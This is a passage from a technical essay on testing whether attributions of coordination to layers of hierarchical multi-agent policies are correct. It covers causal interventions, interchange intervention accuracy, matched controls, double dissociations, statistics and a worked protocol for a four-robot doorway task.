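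The percentages measure influence on actions, so the planner's 14 per cent does not mean that its plans were poor. A good suggestion changes nothing if the executor would have made the same choice anyway, and one changed action can decide a whole task. To find out whether the influence helped, one would have to continue each episode from both the original and the changed action and compare the outcomes.

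Dylan and colleagues attribute all of the team's gain to the executor, but their results allow another explanation. Without any improved instructions, a single agent succeeded in 65.7 per cent of tasks. Adding a critic and improving only the critic's instructions raised this to 75.4 per cent, the same rate as improving the executor's instructions in the single agent. The two changes may correct the same mistakes, so that making both would add little to making one. The complete team does not test this, because the automatic search found no improved instructions for its planner or critic. A team that combined the improved executor with the improved critic would test it. Repeating the searches would also be useful, because a second search that improved only the executor reached 73.1 per cent, and the difference between these two executor searches was larger than the difference between the team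 and the single agent.

### From correlation to cause

The critic in that team wrote only when the executor was stuck, so its notes should be most common in episodes that were already going badly. Someone who compared successful and failed episodes might conclude that the critic causes failure. If a robot team's high level tends to issue a certain command when coordination is already easy, someone could just as easily conclude that the command causes success.

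Suppose robots coordinate in 90 per cent of episodes on an open field and 30 per cent on a crowded one, regardless of what command the high level sends. The high level sends a "spread out" command in 80 of 100 open episodes and 20 of 100 crowded ones. The robots then coordinate in 78 per cent of episodes with the command and 42 per cent of those without it, although the command has no effect. Comparing episodes within each type of field would remove the difference, but the engineer can do this only if they thought of crowding and recorded it.

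Béna and Goodman repeat a comparison by the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson. One can infer a car's speed from images of its speedometer, but the images reveal little about what moves the car. Similarly, if the activity of a policy's high level rises before every pass, that level might be causing the pass or registering that a teammate is free.

Yang and colleagues first found a correlation and then ran a causal test to investigate why teams without roles corrected more mistakes. On problems where the first graded answer was wrong, the gemma-4 team with roles submitted an average of 1.27 answers over the whole run, while the team without roles submitted 3.20. The Reviewer often withheld its approval, and each time it did, the team lost a chance to receive feedback. The number of submissions therefore seemed to matter, but the teams also differed in other ways.

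They first cut off the runs of teams without roles once those teams had received as many verdicts as the teams with roles. The remaining difference in corrections across all models and problem sets was 0.9 percentage points in favour of roles (interval −1.4 to +3.3). This supports the explanation only weakly, because no correction is possible in a run that ends after one unfavourable verdict, and many pairs of runs were tied for that reason alone.

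Then they kept the role instructions unchanged and submitted the team's answer in every cycle, whether or not the Reviewer approved. On 400 problems, the share of wrong first answers that the team corrected rose from 19.8 to 61.3 per cent. The Reviewer's refusals had evidently been preventing many corrections. In this team, its power to block submissions had a much larger effect than any improvement it made to the answers, although its title suggests an agent that improves them. The experiment covered one model in one run, and the evaluator always knew the correct answer. A strict reviewer could be an advantage when feedback is expensive or unreliable.

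For robots, the equivalent is to issue the suspected command in randomly chosen episodes and withhold it in others that start from the same states. The proposed replay of recorded pass commands would be such an experiment.

### How far a designer can fix the roles

Engineers can limit what a layer learns by giving the layers different rewards, different inputs or separate training stages, but this does not guarantee that each layer will perform the function they built it for. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of simple networks, makes a distinction that applies here: a modular design guarantees that a system can combine its modules, but not that the modules will specialise.

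Separate rewards determine what training encourages in each layer. Ye and Yang rewarded the high level for reaching the final goal and the low level for reaching the subgoal. The graph could still do most of the high level's work, so the reward did not make that layer indispensable. A reward also does not determine how a layer earns it. If collisions prevent robots from reaching their targets, a low level rewarded only for reaching targets may learn to avoid teammates, which is a form of coordination. A high level may learn to place targets beyond the doors because this makes the robots walk faster. To check for both, one can give the low level hand-written targets and give the high level's targets to a simple controller that walks straight to them.

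A task reward may also not be enough to give the parts different functions. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks with two groups of units, trained on a memory task with two independent channels. The groups took on different functions only when training also minimised the mutual information between them. Otherwise, units responded to a mixture of both channels.

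Restricting a layer's inputs gives a firmer guarantee, but mainly about what the layer cannot do. The soccer robots' skills, for example, can respond to teammates only through the command or through physical effects such as a nudged ball. Béna and Goodman found that separate inputs strongly favoured specialisation, while connections between the modules let information leak across. It therefore matters how much information the command can carry. The soccer team's high level chooses among at most 32 combinations of skill and direction, or 5 bits, five times a second. A command of dozens of continuous numbers could convey far more about teammates, and a low level trained with the high level could learn to use it.

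Training in stages determines when each layer can learn. The low levels of the ants and humanoid footballers were frozen during team training, so they could not learn about teammates at that stage. A frozen layer can still affect how well the team coordinates, for example because a robot that stops quickly has more time to give way. Freezing also does not separate the roles of the layers that continue to train. If engineers later fine-tune all the layers together to improve performance, the previously frozen layers can learn about teammates too.

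A designer can also restrict a component's outputs. Yang and colleagues gave the Planner a message format with no field for a final answer. The Planner never stated one, but a language model that judged a sample of these first cycles still found no real division of labour in 7 to 19 per cent of them, because the format did not stop the Planner from working out the solution. Between 8 and 17 per cent of runs never finished because agents kept producing messages that broke the format's rules. Similarly, a robot's high level that can send only target positions could plan every step of the route internally, and the restriction would not reveal whether it did.

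## Testing whether an attribution is correct

An attribution such as "the high level keeps the robots apart" can be wrong even if every number behind it is accurate. The weakest check is to see whether a second method gives the same answer. A more convincing one is to make an irrelevant change of the same size to the policy and show that the robots still stay apart. It is better still to use the attribution to predict the results of untried interventions. A stronger test is to damage each layer in turn and show that the other layer still does its job. The strongest is to run the whole analysis on a team built so that one known component does the coordinating, and see whether the analysis identifies that component.

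### When two methods agree or disagree

Two attribution methods can agree because they share a flaw. For the two robots at the doors, replacing the low level's output with its average gives an effect of zero, and so does replacing it with the best constant, although the robots cannot advance without the low level.

Attribution methods often disagree because they measure different things. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that defend a computer network. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for the inputs to a single decision, ranked the agent's previous action as the least important input, yet agents without this input did noticeably worse. An agent mainly needs it after a failed attempt to remove an intruder, when it has to try something else, so the input can have a small average effect on decisions and still be useful.

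*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a SHAP ranking of inputs with the effects of removing inputs in groups of simulated prey. The prey have flat policies, so the study concerns inputs rather than policy layers. Each prey observes its own movement and the relative position and orientation of up to six prey and six predators, and it controls its turning and acceleration. It loses a point when a predator touches it and receives a small penalty for moving. No reward favours grouping, but when predators are present the prey learn to face the same way and draw together.

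Mi and colleagues applied SHAP to 50 prey over 500 time steps. The relative position of the nearest predator had the strongest effect on turning, while acceleration hardly depended on any input. They then retrained the prey without certain inputs and tested them on 20 seeds. The prey still aligned and grouped without their neighbours' orientations, but the collective behaviour disappeared when relative positions were removed.

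This matches the ranking only in part. A position ranked first, which fits the collapse, but Mi and colleagues do not specify whether they removed the positions of predators, neighbours or both, so the collapse doesn't confirm that the nearest predator matters most. SHAP explains one turn by one prey, whereas a herd forms over many turns by many prey, so even a high rank for neighbours' orientation would not have implied that herding needs it. The prey were also retrained, so they may have learned to manage without an input that the original prey used.

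The ranking was more useful for acceleration. If acceleration hardly depends on what a prey observes, a constant acceleration should work almost as well. When Mi and colleagues fixed the trained prey's acceleration at its maximum, the prey still formed compact groups.

The ranking itself also gave reason to doubt it, because SHAP assigned different values to the two coordinates of relative position, although the prey's world has no preferred direction. Mi and colleagues suggest this happened because the recorded data favoured some directions and SHAP values depend on context. Symmetry provides a simple check for any attribution method. In the two-door team, for example, the two robots' copies of the high-level policy do mirror-image jobs and should receive equal credit.

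### Controls of the same size

Removing the high level from the two-door team takes away 0.1 units of movement per step. A matched control removes the same amount of forward movement instead. The robots then finish at (18, 2) and (18, −2), still 4 units apart, so the amount of movement removed does not by itself explain the loss of separation when the high level is removed. The robots miss the doors in both cases, so recording only success would not reveal this difference.

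If the low-level policy is learned, the control should also give it commands that are about as unfamiliar to it as those in the intervention. Suppose giving each robot commands from a different episode moves the target positions by 1 metre on average. As a control, one could move all the robots' targets by 1 metre in the same direction. This disturbs the low-level policy but preserves the differences between the robots' commands.

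*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate functions inside language models, includes random controls. In one part of the benchmark, each method selects a circuit, a set of connections that supposedly performs a task. The benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with activity from another input and measures how far the model's behaviour departs from normal, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so a score of 0 is perfect. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, the best method in GPT-2 small scored 0.02 and random circuits scored 0.75. Only the random control showed that a method that looks for similar vectors without intervening did worse than chance in the larger model Llama-3.1, where it scored 0.83 and random circuits scored 0.74.

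### Predicting new interventions

An attribution is more credible if it correctly predicts results that were not used to find it. Mi and colleagues placed a virtual prey, invisible to the other agents, at every point in the space and recorded how the policy would turn it. The turning direction changed abruptly along the lines equidistant from the two nearest predators, which suggested that the prey head for those lines. To test this, Mi and colleagues moved the predators and, in a separate test, pushed the prey. The prey returned to the lines both times and settled about half as far from them as prey in three hand-written swarming models.

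This is better evidence than the ranking because the prediction could have failed. The result also raises doubt about how much the prey coordinate, because animals that each head for the same line will end up together even if they ignore one another. Similarly, in a walled arena, Mi and colleagues made each prey observe the nearest predator as if it were at the prey's own position, which removed all information about the predator's direction. The prey still swirled in a stable pattern, apparently to avoid the walls.

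For networks with more internal structure, researchers often use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out the procedure. One writes the hypothesis as a small program H with an intermediate variable X, and specifies which part of the network N is supposed to hold X. Then one takes two inputs, a base b and a source s. One runs the network on b, but with that part set to the value it has for s, and does the same with X in the program. IIA is the proportion of pairs in a dataset D for which the two outputs match:

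IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b, part from s) = H(b, X from s)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise.

In one version of the two-door team, the high level randomly chooses which robot goes left in each episode. We copy only robot A's commands from a source episode into a base episode and record which door each robot reaches.

| Hypothesis | Source has the same sides as the base | Source has opposite sides | IIA |
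|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot follows its own command | correct | correct | 100% |
| Robot B takes whichever door A leaves free | correct | wrong | 50% |
| The commands have no effect | correct | wrong | 50% |

When the sides are opposite, both robots go to the same door, which only the hypothesis in the top row predicts. When the sides are the same, the swap changes nothing and every hypothesis passes. Using mostly same-side pairs could push all three scores close to 100 per cent, so the test should include many pairs for which the hypotheses make different predictions.

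Mueller and colleagues use IIA to test whether language models carry a one when they add two-digit numbers. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which needs no carrying, the hypothesis predicts that the model will answer 32 instead of 42. They looked for where the carry variable might be with distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in a layer's activity that maximise IIA. Llama-3.1 answered 96 per cent of additions correctly, but its IIA reached only 65 per cent at the best layer. The results for Gemma-2, a smaller model, were no better than chance. A model can therefore add well without any sign that it carries a one, although the search may have missed it. IIA was much higher, at 91 to 100 per cent in the best layer of three models, for the hypothesis that models answer multiple-choice questions by first finding the position of the right answer.

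A hypothesis that claims very little can easily get a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. IIA was 100 per cent at every layer for the hypothesis that the layer's activity contains enough information to determine the sum. The more specific hypothesis that the model had already added X and Y was only partly accurate in the middle layers. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different hypotheses apply to different inputs, leave some inputs unexplained, and report how many inputs an explanation covers along with its accuracy. For a robot team, the hypothesis "the two layers together determine where the robots go" would also score 100 per cent, but it doesn't attribute the behaviour to either layer.

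### A map that can fit anything

A more fundamental objection is that if the search for the variable uses a flexible enough map, the map can do the algorithm's work itself. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, which in effect rotates a layer's activity before the swap and rotates it back afterwards. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, some map gives a perfect IIA between practically any network and any algorithm for the same task. Their assumptions include that each layer's activity still identifies the input and that any desired output can be produced by some activity in each layer. The map can then, in effect, identify both inputs from the activity, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the layer to a state that makes the network give this answer.

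Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, which reached an IIA of 100 per cent on the name task in language models with random weights, even though those models cannot complete sentences. A linear map came close only when the model was fully trained. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work for new inputs, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. But the experiments show that the problem also occurs in practice. Anyone who uses a learned map should run the same search on an untrained network and discount any accuracy it reaches there.

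Restricting the map to linear functions helps but isn't a complete solution. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can store variables non-linearly, though it reports no known case in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps can also find variables that the network never uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with a neuron that registers whether a sentence's subject is male (−1) or female (+1) but has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the model's activity controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If the map treats the diagonal between the two as a single variable, swapping in a subject of the other sex changes the neuron's contribution to that variable by 2 and moves the verb signal by 1, so the subject's sex seems to control the verb. In trained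 models, they found false variables of this kind in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

In a layered team, the commands that pass between layers are already separate from the rest of the policy's activity, so an experimenter can swap whole commands without a learned map. The objection therefore applies mainly to searches for a variable inside a layer, such as "teammate is closest to the ball".

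### Damaging one job at a time

Suppose removing the high level of a policy ruins the team's coordination but not its walking. The high level may coordinate the team, or coordination may just be more fragile, so that any damage would ruin it first. Ruling out the second explanation requires another removal that ruins walking but not coordination. Neuroscientists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

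The two robots provide one. In the table, progress is how far forward each robot gets in 20 steps, and removing a layer means setting its output to zero. The teams in the lower rows behave identically when intact but divide the movement differently between the layers.

| Division of movement | Layer removed | Separation | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 4 | 20 |
| Original | High | 0 | 20 |
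| Original | Low | 4 | 0 |
| Half the forward motion moved to the high level | High | 0 | 10 |
| Half the forward motion moved to the high level | Low | 4 | 10 |
| Each layer supplies half of all motion | High | 2 | 10 |
| Each layer supplies half of all motion | Low | 2 | 10 |

In the original team, each removal destroys one outcome and leaves the other intact. When half the forward motion moves to the high level, removing either layer halves the progress. Keeping the robots apart still depends only on the high level, but no outcome depends only on the low level, so the dissociation is no longer double. If both jobs are split equally, the two removals have identical effects. As with output shares, reward doesn't favour any of these divisions, so training could produce any of them.

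In the middle case, replacing the high level's output with its average instead of zero would leave the progress at 20 units. Replacing the low level's output with its average would again fail to show that level's contribution, because the output is constant.

A team's functions may be separable even when a dissociation test fails to separate them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks that had learned several simple tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli. They scored double dissociations with an index that is 0 when there is none. In networks with a smooth activation function, tanh, removing the neurons most specialised for each task gave 0.00. Removing directions in the networks' joint activity gave 0.37 when the directions were found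 by a rotation and 0.47 when they were found by less restricted linear maps. The two computations were partly separate but spread across the same neurons.

Even if the robots' layers contributed equally to all motion, we could get a perfect double dissociation by removing all the sideways motion, whichever layer supplies it, and then all the forward motion. This would show that keeping apart and moving ahead are separate functions in the team. It wouldn't support the attribution's claim that the layers divide these functions between them.

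### Teams with a known answer

The tests so far compare an attribution with further evidence about the same team. The correct attribution is still unknown, so these tests can all miss an error that affects every method. The alternative is to build a team for which the correct attribution is known and check whether the method finds it.

In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) tested Shapley values for agents by giving three predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, expecting faster predators to catch more prey. Faster predators did catch more, and they had higher Shapley values. When only one predator's speed was varied, its Shapley value rose with its speed. Like the comparison of Agent Importance with recorded individual rewards, this is a useful minimum test, but the differences in speed were large, so many measures would probably detect them.

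Mueller and colleagues used a harder case, a language model trained to complete names through a circuit that they knew in advance. They calculated how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81, and a random ranking scored 0.44, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Measuring the exact effect of each connection one at a time scored only 0.28. The same method had the best score, 0.02, on a test of how well its circuits reproduced the behaviour of GPT-2 small, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly on the known circuit because it is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, and because it ignores how connections work together. The two results come from different models, but they show why testing whether a circuit reproduces behaviour can't replace testing against a known circuit.

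To test attributions to layers, we can build three versions of the two-door team that behave identically when intact. In the first, only the high level receives the robot label. In the second, only the low level does. In the third, the high level sends its usual commands and the low level makes up for any that are missing.

| Who can keep the robots apart | Separation lost without the high level | Separation lost without the low level | High level's output share by length |
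|---|---|---|---|
| Only the high level | 4 | 0 | 9% |
| Only the low level | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Either | 0 | 0 | 9% |

Removing one layer at a time gives the right answer for the first two teams. It misses the redundancy in the last team, which would show up only if both layers were removed. Output share fails in the first row, where the high level does all the coordinating.

Passing a test on artificial teams supports the method, but does not yet show that any particular attribution is correct. Artificial teams are usually simpler than trained ones, so the method may still fail on complications they lack. The artificial team should therefore resemble the real one as closely as possible, for example by using the same robots, networks and task and changing only which layer can observe teammates.

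### Valid statistics for tests that change as they run

Experimenters rarely fix every detail of a test in advance. They look at the results after, say, 100 episodes, continue if the answer is unclear, and try more interventions of the kind that caused failures. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this, because repeated checks give experimenters more chances to stop when the results look conclusive by chance.

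Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a remedy for any score between 0 and 1, such as IIA. One must first state which inputs and interventions the claim covers, since the target is the average score over exactly these. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, the average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this is 4.3 percentage points. To allow for checking after every test, Asiaee divides δ among all possible stopping points and replaces it in the formula with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These add up to δ over all n. After 1,000 tests the margin is 9.5 points, so the freedom to stop at any time roughly doubles it.

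A more efficient version takes account of how much the scores vary. For each possible value of the true average, imagine a gambler who bets against it at odds that would be fair if it were correct. The gambler betting against the correct value is unlikely ever to multiply the initial stake by 20, so one can reject any value whose gambler does, with a 5 per cent risk of rejecting the correct one. In one experiment on a compressed image classifier, this method needed 64 tests to establish an accuracy of at least 90 per cent, while the simpler one needed 1,141.

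Asiaee's method also lets the experimenter search for failures. Suppose that a tenth of the planned interventions replace the commands of two robots at once, and these begin to produce failures. The experimenter can draw 70 per cent of further tests from the original plan and use the other 30 per cent for double replacements only. Double replacements then make up 0.7 × 10 + 30 = 37 per cent of the tests, so each one gets a weight of 10/37, or 0.27, and every other test gets a weight of 90/63, or 1.43. With these weights, the average still estimates the result for the original plan. However, searching for failures can increase the number of tests needed to confirm a high accuracy. With the image classifier, it raised the number from 64 to 131.

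The choice of interventions can matter more than any of this. The compressed classifier matched the original in 99 per cent of tests when each of its units had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but in 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Anyone who tries many components and reports the best must also divide the error allowance δ by the number tried. Asiaee acknowledges that a measure can be estimated precisely without capturing the mechanism of interest.

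### Why the trained team is the unit of replication

These intervals apply to one trained network. A claim about a design, such as "in this kind of team, the high level does the coordinating", needs several training runs, because the layers may divide the work differently each time. If an experimenter trains n teams and tests each in m episodes, the standard error of the average effect is

√(σ²_team/n + σ²_episode/(nm)),

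where σ_team is the standard deviation of the true effect between teams and σ_episode the standard deviation between episodes of one team. Suppose both are 1 unit of separation. Five teams with 200 episodes each give a standard error of 0.45 units. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent would give 0.04, ten times too small. Ten teams with only 20 episodes each give 0.32, a better result from a fifth of the episodes, although training the additional teams may cost far more than testing them.

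The average may also describe none of the teams. If five teams lose all 4 units of separation when the high level is removed and another five lose none, the average loss is 2 units, but no team lost 2. It is better to show every team's result. Even when all ten teams tested rely on the high level, the data are compatible with a true proportion as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With five out of five, it could be as low as 55 per cent.

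An attribution may also fail outside the conditions of training. Suppose two training runs both solve the door task, but robot A goes left in one and right in the other. In each team, the high level supplies all 4 units of separation. If we pair robot A from one team with robot B from the other, they go to the same door. The high levels had learned a fixed arrangement rather than how to adapt to a partner, and tests with the original partners could not reveal this.

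Changing the team's size also changes the success rate expected by chance. Two robots choosing between two doors at random take different ones half of the time, but three robots choosing among three doors all take different ones in only 22 per cent of episodes. Random commands would therefore lower success by 50 percentage points in the smaller team and 78 in the larger one, even if the high level did the same job in both. A component's contribution can also depend on the task. Guo and colleagues' learned planner helped far more when agents had goals to divide up than when each had its own, so the attribution should name the task.

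### A protocol for a two-layer team

For example, four walking robots might have to pass through a doorway wide enough for one. The high level sends each robot a target position every second, and both levels observe teammates. The claim to test is that the high level determines which robot goes first and the low level only carries this out.

Before looking at any test results, the engineers write down the claim, the measures and the thresholds. They use two trained teams to work out the details and ten new ones for the test itself. Coordination is the percentage of occasions on which two robots reach the doorway together and go through one at a time without touching. Walking is measured separately, as speed towards the current target. For the chance level, the engineers overlay recorded paths of robots from different episodes and count how often they would have gone through one at a time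 anyway. The main result is the proportion of coordination above chance that an intervention destroys:

L = (C_intact − C_altered) / (C_intact − C_chance).

If coordination is 90 per cent in the intact team, 50 per cent after the intervention and 40 per cent by chance, L is (90 − 50)/(90 − 40), or 80 per cent.

Each team then runs from the same 200 starting states under seven conditions, which makes 14,000 episodes in all.

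| Condition | Change | Prediction if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | Serves as the comparison |
| Mismatched commands | Each robot gets targets from a different episode, recorded at a similar distance from the doorway | L is above 50%, walking unchanged |
| Matched control | All targets shift in one direction, by as much as the mismatch moved them on average | L is near zero |
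| Low level misinformed | The low level receives teammates' positions from another episode | L is near zero |
| Low level weakened | Its outputs shrink until the robots walk a quarter more slowly | Walking suffers, L is near zero |
| Exchanged commands | The two robots nearest the doorway swap targets | They go through in the opposite order |
| Mismatched and misinformed | Both changes together | L is about the same as with mismatched commands alone |

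The engineers weaken the low level instead of removing it because without it the robots would fall over and never reach the doorway. Together with the mismatched commands, this condition tests for a double dissociation. The exchange tests a prediction against a rival explanation, that the low level lets the nearest robot go first. If the rival explanation were correct, the order would stay the same. The last condition tests for redundancy.

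The engineers should first try the same analysis on two artificial teams, one in which only the high level observes teammates and one in which only the low level does. The person running the analysis shouldn't know which team is which. If the analysis credits the wrong layer in either team, the engineers need a better method before they can test the claim.

Each team contributes one value of L per condition. If the ten values for mismatched commands average 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, the 95 per cent interval runs from 56 to 84 per cent and the prediction holds. With a standard deviation of 40, the interval would run from 41 to 99 per cent, and the engineers would need more teams. Finally, they repeat the main conditions with partners from other training runs, with three and five robots, and with a second doorway. If the prediction fails there, the claim applies only to the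 original conditions.

The claim that the high level decides who goes first is wrong if the interval for mismatched commands lies entirely below 50 per cent. It is also wrong if a matched control does as much damage as the mismatch, since the robots would then be reacting to strange commands in general. The same is true if misinforming the low level destroys most of the coordination, or if the robots keep their original order after exchanging targets. If some teams pass every test and others clearly fail, the high level decides who goes first in the teams that pass, but the design does not guarantee it.
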